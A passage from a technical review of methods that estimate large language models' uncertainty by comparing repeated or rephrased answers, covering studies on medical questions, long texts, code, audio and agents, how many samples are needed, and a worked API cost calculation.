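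In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas describe a method designed for closed models. They ask the model several rephrased versions of a question and estimate its uncertainty from how similar the answers are. They give rephrasing rules simple enough to memorise and propose a theory of why the estimates are calibrated. They report significantly better calibration than their baseline, though calibration is a different problem from ranking right answers above wrong ones.

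SPUQ changes both the wording and the temperature at random, then measures how much the answers vary. In Wang and Zhang's tests on GPT-5-mini, it led SelfCheckGPT by only 0.019, a difference that could be due to chance. Since that model doesn't accept a temperature setting, the variation probably came from the changes in wording and the default sampling.

Song and colleagues use rewording differently. They have ChatGPT write nine paraphrases of each question, ask the model all ten versions several times, and compare the similarities among the questions with the similarities among the answers. One matrix, Pₓ, holds the similarities between questions, with each row scaled to add up to 1. A second matrix, P_y, does the same for one answer to each question. If qᵢ is the ith diagonal entry of the product P_y Pₓ, the score is

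H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

They average this score over many random selections from the repeated answers. If all ten questions were equally similar, every entry of Pₓ and every qᵢ would be 1/10, and the score would be ln 10 = 2.30 whatever the answers were. The method therefore depends on differences between the paraphrases, which perfect paraphrases would not have. This may explain why questions made by replacing, deleting and recombining words gave better results than ChatGPT's paraphrases. Such edits can also change the question's meaning, in which case a different answer may be correct.

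The table gives average AUROCs for GPT-3.5 over five sets of trivia, science, general knowledge and mathematics questions.

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 |
| Degree score | 0.66 |
| Inv-Entropy, one answer per wording | 0.68 |
| Inv-Entropy, several answers per wording | 0.74 |

Most of the improvement over the degree score appeared only when Song and colleagues drew several answers per wording, so much of it may come from the extra sampling. The individual AUROCs have error margins of about 0.05. The baselines also look unreliable. Kernel language entropy had AUROCs between 0.33 and 0.36 on all five sets, so reversing its ranking would have beaten guessing. It was among the best dispersion scores in Wang and Zhang's comparison, and a sign error could explain the difference.

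Users of the newest closed models can reword a question to replace some of the variation that a temperature setting used to provide. Rewording needs no special access, and tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that it can expose errors that depend on one phrasing. But it doesn't let the user adjust randomness in controlled steps, and results from two models may differ because one is more sensitive to wording. The most informative design is to sample several answers to each wording and report disagreement within wordings separately from disagreement between them. The user should also check that every wording asks for the same fact.

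### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Fadeeva and colleagues report results for base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, although comparing the two versions was not their aim. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios, averaged over six question sets, for the dissimilarity of ten random samples and for the probability of a single answer.

| Model | Dissimilarity, base | Dissimilarity, instruction-tuned | Probability, base | Probability, instruction-tuned |
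|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.505 | 0.379 | 0.410 | 0.344 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.630 | 0.206 | 0.471 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.477 | 0.327 | 0.376 | 0.289 |

Both scores were less useful for the instruction-tuned versions, and dissimilarity lost more than probability did. One possible reason is that post-training makes wrong answers as consistent as right ones, which would be expected if training rewards a model for always giving its best guess. The tuned temperatures above 1 also suggest that instruction-tuned models concentrate too much probability on their leading answers. But one of the two objectives used to tune the temperatures deliberately flattens the probabilities where the model's first choice is wrong, which may have raised the temperatures.

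The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Instruction-tuned models may also differ in accuracy and may write longer or differently worded answers, which affects both the similarity measure and the automatic grading. Counting meaning clusters for each version of a model on the same questions, separately for right and wrong answers, would show more directly whether training had reduced the variety of answers.

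### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning can make a single reply look more certain than the model's behaviour over many replies, as in the earlier Canberra example. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports this problem in models that reason before they label content, with label probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Estimating each label's probability from several reasoning runs moved some of the extreme probabilities towards the middle. It also improved recall at 90% precision, which is the share of target cases found when 90% of the flagged cases are correct. At temperatures up to 1, more runs gave better results, with diminishing returns. The best temperatures were between 0.7 and 1.

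This is evidence that repeated samples can recover uncertainty that isn't visible in a single reply. It doesn't show whether reinforcement learning reduced the variety of reasoning runs. Testing that would require comparing the same model before and after the training.

When a model's reasoning is visible, a more detailed test is possible. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) samples several completions at each step of a reasoning chain and checks whether the entropy of the answers falls steadily. Chains with a steady fall were correct more often than the others, by 23 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1. The paper attributes the smaller gap at temperature 1 to noise unrelated to the model's uncertainty. But with 300 chains at each temperature, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the evidence for a trend is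 weak. The method requires restarting the model partway through its reasoning, which users cannot do when the interface returns only a summary or the final answer.

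## Studies on medical questions, long texts, code and audio

Most of the evidence comes from questions with short answers that a program can check against a reference. Treatment plans, biographies and computer programs are harder to compare. Researchers have tested repeated sampling on all of these, using exam questions, archived cases and benchmark tasks. They did not observe people using the method at work.

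### Diagnosis and treatment questions

In an early medical study, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, researchers drew 41 answers per question from Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and counted how many agreed. When they withheld answers to the 45% of MedQA's medical exam questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

Savage, Wang and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, removed the answer options to make the task more like clinical work. They used 418 MedQA questions, 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 105 scenarios they wrote themselves. Four models answered each question 15 times. Two physicians graded each answer independently, agreeing 93% of the time, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the AUROC of each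 model's best agreement score.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Agreement between samples usually ranked answers better than token probabilities or stated confidence did. It worked less well on treatment questions for three of the four models. Savage and colleagues suggest that many of these questions have several partly correct answers but only one "best" choice. Samples may then differ because several treatments are reasonable, and this variation is aleatoric uncertainty.

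The choice of agreement measure affected calibration more than ranking. Similarity between embeddings ranked answers best, but nearly all its values lay between 0.8 and 1, so readers could not interpret them as probabilities. Using GPT-4 to count the answers that matched the most common one gave a slightly worse ranking but better-calibrated scores. Calibration may be worse on other questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that agreement among samples was overconfident for o1, Gemini Pro and two DeepSeek models on clinical problems that they often got wrong. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

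Requiring complete agreement can also reject many correct answers. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* covers 7,200 sets of five answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. Each set contained an average of 2.25 different options when the majority answer was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. Random guessing would give 3.05, so many of the wrong majorities were probably close to guesses. But all five samples agreed on only 15% of the questions with a correct majority, so accepting only unanimous answers would have discarded the other 85%.

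### What specialists found in the clusters

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. The team rewrote them to call for short answers and had the model answer each one ten times. The journal version, *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, reports a final count of 1,670 questions.

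GPT-4o answered about half of the questions correctly. Discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 at temperature 1, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. Its AUROC fell to 0.67 at temperature 0.2. Savage and colleagues saw no such effect, but they compared only temperatures of 0.5 and 1.

The grading rule favoured semantic entropy. It graded an answer from the largest cluster, but counted the answer as wrong if two clusters tied for largest. Ten answers that all differed therefore had the highest possible semantic entropy and were always marked wrong. How much this raised the AUROC depends on how many questions had ties.

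Three specialists then reviewed 105 of the questions, along with the sampled answers and their clusters. They found the clustering fully correct for only 30% of the questions, meaning that all answers in a cluster shared the same meaning and no two clusters had the same meaning. Despite these mistakes, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose to 0.97 when the specialists decided which answers were correct, while that of perplexity was 0.57.

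The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. The published percentages imply that the specialists judged the largest cluster correct on only 22 questions, and that 19 of these were among the 21 questions with a single cluster. On those 21 questions, they accepted the cluster 90% of the time but accepted the answer with the lowest perplexity, which belonged to that cluster, only 57% of the time. They seem to have judged clusters and individual answers by different standards, so the gap between 0.97 and 0.57 may partly reflect the labels. The specialists' more useful finding is that the program that compared meanings made some mistake on most questions. A user of a closed model can check for such mistakes by reading the samples.

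### Medical images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 706 questions about archived medical images. Each model answered each question 15 times at temperature 1, and the researchers graded a separate answer at temperature 0.1. They rejected every question with a discrete semantic entropy above 0.69 nats (0.3 in the base-10 units they used).

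| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Questions kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 334 | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 499 | 68.3% |

The paper prints 63.8% for the last figure, but its results for the two image collections add up to 68.3%, which also matches the improvement it reports.

In the larger collection, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59% to 79%, and much of the improvement came from rejecting one type of question. The filter removed 114 of the 125 questions about abnormalities, a type that GPT-4o answered correctly only 14% of the time, and kept most of the easy questions about the type of scan. If accuracy within each type had stayed the same, the change in mix would still have raised overall accuracy to 73%. A hospital whose questions were all about abnormalities would see a smaller benefit.

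Of the 31 abnormality questions that passed the filter, GPT-4.1 answered only three correctly, a lower rate than without the filter. Its answers to the other 28 were wrong but varied little or not at all between samples. Wienholt and colleagues also show a case in which GPT-4o gave the same wrong scan type in all 15 samples. They describe the study as a proof of concept and advise against acting on any answer that a radiologist hasn't verified.

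In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested newer closed models on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching site. Each model answered each case 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers also tested a combined score, which multiplies each answer's share of the samples by its average stated confidence and takes the highest product. The table gives AUROCs.

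| Model | Largest share | First stated confidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.790 | 0.532 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.740 | 0.719 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.706 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.577 | 0.597 | 0.629 |

With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the ranking of the three scores is uncertain. For the three reasoning models, however, agreement outperformed guessing by more than chance would explain. Their interfaces fixed the temperature at 1, so users of models without a temperature setting would sample in much the same way.

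### Checking a long text one claim at a time

Two pages about the same person rarely agree on everything, so comparing whole pages reveals little. SelfCheckGPT checks individual sentences, but even one sentence may contain several facts. Claim-level methods therefore have a language model split the text into claims of one fact each. For each claim, a judging model then decides whether each of the other samples supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

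Suppose a model writes, "The painter Anna Ancher, born in Skagen in 1859, married Michael Ancher in 1884 and studied in Paris." The only error is the year of the marriage; they married in 1880. The table shows how ten more biographies might compare.

| Claim | Support | Contradict | Don't mention | Share without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a painter | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She was born in Skagen | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
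| She was born in 1859 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| She married Michael Ancher in 1884 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| She studied in Paris | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |

At most two of the ten biographies can support the whole sentence, so a sentence-level score would be at least 0.8 and would not show which part is false. The claim-level scores correctly flag the marriage date. They also flag the studies in Paris, which are real but missing from most short biographies.

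One remedy is to count only the samples that mention the subject. The marriage date then scores 6/8, or 0.75, and the studies in Paris score 0. But this rule can't assess an invented detail that no other sample mentions. An alternative is to ask about each claim directly, for example "Where did Anna Ancher study?", and measure how much the new answers vary. This avoids the omission problem, although a question such as "When did she study in Paris?" assumes part of the claim.

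Graph-based scores use the same judgements to build a graph that links each claim to the samples that support it. A claim's number of links, one measure of its centrality, is its support count. Other centrality measures also depend on which samples support the claim, so a sample that agrees with the others on most points can count for more than one that doesn't.

Splitting a text also adds errors of its own:

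- A claim can lose its context. "She married him in 1880" means nothing to the judging model if the claim no longer identifies the couple.
- The splitting model may drop a qualification, turning "may have studied in Paris" into "studied in Paris".
- The average for a passage depends on how finely the model splits it. Ten trivial claims about a painter's nationality and profession can hide one wrong date.
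- Mistakes accumulate. A text with 30 claims and ten comparison samples needs 300 judgements, and a judging model that is right 95% of the time would get about 15 of them wrong.

Splitting a long text into claims doesn't help if the model has confused two people with the same name, because it may repeat every claim about the wrong person in every sample.

Scores for whole texts can still be useful for deciding which replies to check. Seifi and colleagues tested twelve open-weight models on 278 image questions that called for long replies. Kernel language entropy from ten samples had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the highest token entropy in a reply. The method has more variation to measure in long replies than in short ones. In models with 26 to 72 billion parameters, however, asking the model whether its own reply was true worked better, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.72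 for kernel language entropy. Asking the model required log-probabilities, because the score was the probability of the word "true".

Even so, the best scores left most long replies unusable under a modest safety requirement. With the error rate limited to 20%, the models could answer only 33% of the questions using kernel language entropy and 36% using self-evaluation. Each score also applies to the whole reply, so a person would still have to find the mistake. Wienholt and colleagues consider RadFlag, which compares several complete reports, well suited to full radiology reports but computationally heavy.

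### Running programs on the same inputs

Comparing programs by running them works only if the inputs reveal their differences. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that rounds a number to the nearest whole number. One sampled program uses Python's built-in rounding, and another adds 0.5 and drops the fraction. Both return 1 for 1.2 and 4 for 3.7, so a test with only those inputs would not distinguish them. For 2.5, the first returns 2, because Python rounds a half to the nearest even number, and the second returns 3.

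Valentin and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 inputs per task by altering the task's examples, for instance by changing values or shuffling lists. For each input, they picked two of the ten sampled programs at random and compared their outputs. They did this for all 16 models on their two sets of Python exercises, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164 tasks).

Disagreement appeared on 69% of the failing tasks in MBPP and 66% of those in HumanEval. A task counted as failing if the researchers saw even one wrong output, so these figures don't give the chance of catching an error in a particular program. The amount of disagreement matched the amount of error only roughly, with a rank correlation of 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

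Sampling settings mattered more than the number of test inputs. For GPT-4o, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81% on MBPP and from 56% to 76% on HumanEval. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 added about six percentage points on each set.

Disagreement worked much better for comparing models than for judging single tasks. Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed no disagreement, and separately by how many showed no errors. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.92 and 0.94. A developer without reference solutions could therefore use disagreement to compare models, although a model that repeats its errors would rank too high.

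Coding tasks can also have more than one correct output. The request to round a number doesn't specify what to do with 2.5, so both programs might be acceptable. Their disagreement reveals a gap in the request, which is useful to know before anyone uses the code. The exercises were also short, self-contained functions. A change to a large software project can affect files, databases and screens, so comparing return values isn't enough to compare two versions of it.

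### Audio and mixed media

In audio, agreement between samples failed completely as a measure of uncertainty for one closed model. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested models that accept sound, images and text together. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a closed model, and MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open one, each answered questions from the UNO-Bench benchmark six times. The researchers compared the share of answers in the largest cluster with the spread of the answers' embeddings (their average distance from the mean). The table gives the AUROCs.

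| Questions | Number | Gemini, largest share | Gemini, embedding spread | MiniCPM, largest share | MiniCPM, embedding spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 1,000 | 0.451 | 0.665 | 0.724 | 0.712 |
| Visual only | 1,480 | 0.723 | 0.617 | 0.676 | 0.596 |
| Audio and visual, multiple choice | 1,000 | 0.563 | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.498 |
| Audio and visual, open answer | 250 | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.678 | 0.500 |

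An AUROC of 0.451 means Gemini's samples agreed slightly more often on wrong audio answers than on right ones. The standard error is at least about 0.02, so the true value might be close to 0.5, but either way, agreement didn't help find errors. Audio itself wasn't the cause, because the same score had an AUROC of 0.724 for MiniCPM on the same questions.

Among questions with the same largest share, embedding spread still helped distinguish Gemini's correct audio answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.751. Embeddings reflect differences in wording and detail that clustering is designed to discard, and on these questions such differences may have been greater when the model was wrong. But embedding spread did worse than agreement in the other seven comparisons in the table, so this result isn't a reason to prefer it in general. For MiniCPM, it was no better than guessing on questions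 that combined sound and images.

Ghinassi and colleagues also propose scores based on the written reasoning. They embed each step and measure how closely the steps relate to one another and to the sounds or images in the question. Weighting each sample's vote by such a score raised Gemini's average AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.605, and the method requires the model's full reasoning. They advise testing a score on a small labelled sample for each model and each type of input before relying on it, and this advice applies to any dispersion score.

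### Agents and deployed products

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools and deciding what to do next. A small early difference can lead two runs to different conclusions, so comparing the final results captures variation from the whole process.

In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated patients built from real hospital records. An AI agent questioned each patient, requested examinations and tests, and gave a diagnosis. The main analysis used GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model that a hospital can run itself, on 551 cases with five complete runs each. Agreement between the five diagnoses had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the model's internal probabilities. Agreement was also the best score for diagnoses in three other open-weight models. When agreement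 was high, accuracy was at least 99% regardless of the internal probabilities, which suggests that users of a closed model would lose little by not having them.

At an agreement threshold of 0.90, the agent could handle 272 of the 551 cases (49.4%) with 98.9% accuracy. Three of its 52 errors were in this group. The other 279 cases would go to a doctor, although the agent had diagnosed about 82% of them correctly.

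The 98.9% also depends on how difficult the cases are. The agent was right on 91% of them before filtering. If it were right only 70% of the time in another clinic, and the threshold still passed the same fractions of correct and incorrect diagnoses, the error rate among the accepted cases would rise from 1.1% to 4.4%.

Physicians reviewed 181 of the cases without knowing which diagnosis came from the agent. In 4.4% of these cases, they considered the agent's diagnosis valid and the one in the hospital record invalid. In one case, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, a painful inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, which was also the diagnosis in the radiology report. The hospital record listed diverticulitis because the coding system had no code for epiploic appendagitis. An automatic comparison would count the agent's answer as a confident error, so some of a model's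 apparent repeated errors may be errors in the labels.

Repeating a run is easy in a simulation because every run starts from the same record. A real patient can't be interviewed five times from the same starting point, and an agent that sends a message or changes a file may alter the conditions for the next run. The repeated runs would have to use a copy of the system, or the agent would have to propose its actions without carrying them out.

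No published study appears to have measured repeated sampling in a deployed product. Such a study would need to count how many errors got past the filter and how many correct answers people checked unnecessarily, and observe how people respond to the scores. Wienholt and colleagues suggest that radiologists might trust the remaining answers too much once a filter has removed the doubtful ones, or might stop using a system that rejects half their questions. They call for prospective studies, which would follow clinicians as they use the system.

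## How many samples are needed and what they cost

The studies described so far mostly drew between 5 and 50 answers per question. Developers whose product answers thousands of questions a day would pay for every sample, so they need to know how few are enough. Five samples give little information about any single question, but with five for each, developers can rank a few hundred questions by risk reasonably well.

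### What a run of matching answers shows

If the most likely answer has probability p, the chance that all n samples give it is pⁿ. With p = 0.55, five samples all give that answer about 5% of the time. Five matching samples therefore can't rule out, at the usual 5% significance level, a 45% chance that the next answer will differ. For n matching samples, the largest chance of a different answer that can't be ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

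| Matching samples | Highest chance of a different next answer | Chance of never seeing a meaning with 10% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

The middle column is a worst case. For most questions with ten matching answers, the true probability of that answer is probably much higher, but ten samples aren't enough to tell which questions those are. Estimates are just as imprecise when only some of the samples agree. If six of ten samples give 1890, the 95% confidence interval for that answer's true probability runs from 0.26 to 0.88.

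Drawing more samples helps detect some confident errors. A wrong answer with a probability of 95% appears in all of five samples 77% of the time, all of ten 60% of the time and all of fifty 8% of the time. If its probability is 99.9%, it still appears in all fifty 95% of the time. As with a higher temperature, extra samples help find errors only if right answers tend to have a larger lead over the alternatives than wrong answers do.

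### Why few samples understate entropy

Discrete semantic entropy is too low on average when the number of samples, n, is small. The first Skagen model, with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.90 nats. Two samples match 46% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and differ 54% of the time, which gives 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.37. The average rises to 0.67 with five samples and 0.78 with ten. For larger samples, the shortfall is roughly (K − 1) / (2n), where K is the number of possible meanings.

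The shortfall arises partly because a small sample misses rare meanings. It grows with the number of meanings, so it is largest for the questions on which the model is most uncertain. Because the shortfall differs between questions, it can affect their ranking.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a few days of sightings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow their solution. If f₁ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once among n samples, the Good-Turing estimate of coverage is

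C = 1 − f₁ / n

Coverage here is the share of the model's probability that belongs to meanings already seen. Many one-off meanings suggest that more remain unseen. The Chao-Shen estimate of entropy then uses C to correct the observed shares pₖ:

H = −Σ C pₖ ln(C pₖ) / (1 − (1 − C pₖ)ⁿ)

Multiplying by C lowers the observed shares to leave some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability appears at least once in the sample, so dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight to make up for those the sample missed. In the 6-3-1 split, one of the ten samples has a meaning that appears only once, so C is 0.9 and the corrected entropy is 1.06 instead of 0.90.

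McCabe and colleagues keep the formula but estimate coverage as k / S, where k is the number of meanings observed and S is an estimate of the total number. S is the larger of kn / (n − f₁) and the eigenvalue score described earlier. If all n answers differ in meaning, n − f₁ is zero, so they use the eigenvalue score alone. For the 6-3-1 split, a perfect entailment model gives S = 3.3 and the same entropy of 1.06.

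The test of these estimates used five open-weight models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The reference value was semantic entropy from 100 samples, weighted by token probabilities. The table gives the mean squared error of estimates from ten samples, averaged over the five models.

| Question set | Uncorrected | Chao-Shen | McCabe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
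| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Questions with several right answers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The new estimate had the lowest error for every model and question set. But an error of 0.77 on BioASQ means that a typical estimate was off by almost 0.9 nats, when the uncorrected entropy from ten samples can be at most 2.30. The correction can also overshoot. If nine answers agree and one differs, the corrected entropy is 0.53, but the true entropy is only 0.06 if the odd answer has a true probability of 1%. McCabe and colleagues found three questions where a rare answer appeared early and inflated the estimate by about this much.

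The correction also improved error detection. Among eleven methods, discrete semantic entropy ranked between 7th and 11th, and the corrected version ranked 4th or 5th. Kernel language entropy and two estimates of the number of meanings did at least as well. But when all ten answers match, no meaning appears just once, so the estimated coverage is 100% and the corrected entropy is still zero.

### A Bayesian estimate

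Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, treat the true probabilities as unknown and average the entropy over all the values they might have. Their starting belief is a Dirichlet distribution, which works as if each of K possible meanings had already appeared α times. If meaning j then appears cⱼ times in N samples, the expected entropy is

E[H] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σⱼ (cⱼ + α) / (N + Kα) × ψ(cⱼ + α + 1)

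Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With three possible meanings and α = 1, two matching samples score 0.78, five score 0.63 and ten score 0.47. The 6-3-1 split scores 0.91. Unlike the discrete estimate, this score doesn't indicate certainty after only two matching answers. It still can't rank questions that each have ten matching answers, because they all get the same score.

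The number of possible meanings is also unknown in practice, so the method uses 200 training questions to find how many meanings usually occur. It then computes the estimate for each possible number and takes a weighted average.

The version that performed well also uses the probability of each sampled text. A meaning must be at least as probable as the combined probability of the distinct sampled texts that express it, which rules out many distributions that the counts alone would allow. Ciosek and colleagues call this condition key to their results. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the twelve combinations of the three open-weight models and four question sets they tested.

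| Samples | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian, with text probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

With only one sample, there is no disagreement to measure, so all the information in the first row's Bayesian score comes from the text's probability. Users of the newest closed models can compute only the version that counts meanings, so they shouldn't expect the same benefit. They also shouldn't expect to match the paper's main result, that the method detects errors as well as semantic entropy with only 59% as many samples.

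### How detection improves with more samples

The discrete column of the table shows diminishing returns. The second sample adds 0.18 to the AUROC, and the next three together add 0.09. *Functional Entropy* (2026) found the same pattern in code, comparing generated programs by whether they function the same way. In Python, its AUROCs rose steeply up to four samples, and with five samples most models were within 0.01 to 0.02 of their ten-sample scores. The AUROC of a simpler score, the cosine similarity between programs, levelled off after three samples for most models.

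Wang and Zhang varied the number of samples only for their smallest model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. The AUROC of dispersion scores generally rose with the number of samples. Averages of stated confidence did not improve as steadily. Hamidieh and colleagues also found small gains between 5 and 20 samples.

A few samples are enough for ranking because the errors in individual estimates partly average out over many questions. Extra samples also break ties, since twenty answers can form 627 combinations of cluster sizes, while ten can form only 42. Neither effect helps with errors that the model repeats every time, so AUROC levels off below 1 no matter how many samples are drawn.

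Developers can measure this curve for their own questions without paying for a new set of samples at each size. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) draws only ten answers per question, because each reasoning run is long and expensive, then repeatedly picks K of the ten at random and computes the AUROC. The average over these picks estimates the AUROC for K samples. The spread between picks becomes misleadingly small as K approaches ten, because the picks share more of the same answers. At K = 10 the picks are identical and the spread is zero, although a new set of ten samples could give a different AUROC.

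### A worked bill

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it set the price at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a question has 300 tokens and the model produces 1,500 billed tokens in reply. The cost is

300 × $8 / 1,000,000 + 1,500 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.0024 + $0.06 = $0.0624

Ten further samples cost $0.62, for a total of $0.69. For a thousand questions, the bill rises from $62 to $686.

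Most of the 1,500 tokens may be reasoning that the user never sees. The model's adaptive thinking is always on, and providers bill reasoning as output, so a one-word answer can cost as much as a full page. If a harder question takes 10,000 billed tokens, one reply costs $0.40 and ten further samples cost $4.02. A lower effort setting would reduce the bill but also change the distribution of answers.

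Caching saves little in this example. A provider charges less to reread a prompt it has already processed and stored, but the discount applies only to input, and even free input would cut the cost of the ten samples by less than 4%. Caching saves more when each request includes a long document. With 50,000 input tokens per request, ten further samples cost $4.60, of which $4.00 is for input. In October, Anthropic lowered the price of cache reads on Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 5% of the normal input price. A discount of that size on Fable 5.2 would reduce the $4.60 to about $0.80, plus the cost of storing the prompt. One request has to store the prompt before others can read it, so the provider may charge full price for all ten requests if they are sent at the same moment.

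Sending ten requests at once reduces the delay from about ten times that of a single request to that of the slowest of the ten. If each reply has a 10% chance of taking more than a minute, at least one of the ten will take that long 65% of the time. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2, which produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price. In fast mode, ten further samples would cost $1.25.

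Comparing the answers adds to the cost. Checking all 45 pairs among ten answers for entailment in both directions takes 90 judgements, or 110 if the answer that the user will receive is included. This is cheap with a small entailment model on the user's own computer, but not with a large hosted model. If Fable 5.2 read 400 tokens and produced 200 billed tokens for each judgement, 90 judgements would cost $1.01, more than the ten samples.

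The program can avoid many of these judgements. The clustering shortcut described earlier takes 9 comparisons, or 18 judgements, when all ten answers match. Identical texts need no judgement, and checking for them first also prevents a mistake that Ciosek and colleagues found in the semantic entropy code, which in rare cases put identical answers into different clusters.

In many uses, people's time costs more than the samples. In the earlier calibration example, which had 400 questions and 128 wrong answers, ten samples per question would cost $250 at the prices above. A person who checked all 200 answers whose samples did not fully agree would find 98 errors and 102 correct answers. At five minutes each, this would take almost 17 hours, and the other 30 errors would remain among the unanimous answers. A score that flagged fewer correct answers would help this user much more than halving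 the number of samples.

### Cheaper methods and what they give up

The table compares several ways to reduce the bill, using the $0.0624 reply as an example. Each cost includes the answer the user receives but leaves out the cost of comparing answers.

| Method | Requests per question | Cost per 1,000 questions | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten further samples every time | 11 | $686 | Missed |
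| Stop if the first three samples match | 4 to 11 | $250 to $686 | Missed |
| Resample only the most doubtful 30% | 4 on average | $250 | Missed, unless the first check flags them |
| Small model that predicts dispersion | 1 | $62 plus training | Mostly missed |
| Small model that imitates the closed model | 1 | $62 plus training | Sometimes detected |

#### Stopping early

A system can sometimes stop sampling early without changing its decision. Suppose it accepts an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agree. If the first five samples are 1890, 1889, 1890, 1892 and 1889, no year can reach eight, so the system can stop and flag the question. It can also stop as soon as eight samples agree.

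Stopping after three matching answers saves more samples, but it is riskier because many unsettled questions would look settled. The first Skagen model gives three matching answers 24% of the time, but ten only 0.6% of the time. In the calibration example, the 200 unanimous questions would take three samples each and the others at most ten, which saves at least 35% of the samples.

Ciosek and colleagues use a more flexible rule based on their Bayesian estimate. They keep sampling until the variance of the estimated entropy falls below a chosen limit, so harder questions get more samples. (The inequality in the paper points the other way, but the explanation beside it makes the intended rule clear.) Their tests of this rule, like their other results, relied on text probabilities.

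Any rule that stops when answers agree spends least on the errors that a model always repeats, and it accepts them.

#### Sampling only doubtful cases

A system can ask the model to state its confidence with the first answer and resample only when that confidence is low. This is a reasonable first check because a single stated confidence can rank answers well, as it did on GPT-5-mini. However, the system won't catch answers that the model states confidently but would change if asked again.

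Resampling can make the result worse if agreement among the samples overrides the model's reported confidence. Suppose the model reports low confidence in a wrong answer but repeats it in all ten samples. If the system removes the low-confidence flag because the samples match, the user loses a correct warning. A safer rule keeps the flag even when the samples agree.

#### Training a small model to predict dispersion

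Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, need repeated samples only during training. They drew 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions at temperature 1 and converted the answers into embeddings. They then trained a small network, the student, to take the large model's internal state at the end of the question and predict the distribution of the embeddings. The student has between 0.6 and 10 million parameters and gives its estimate before the large model starts to answer.

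The uncertainty score is the Rényi entropy of the predicted distribution q:

H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z)² dz

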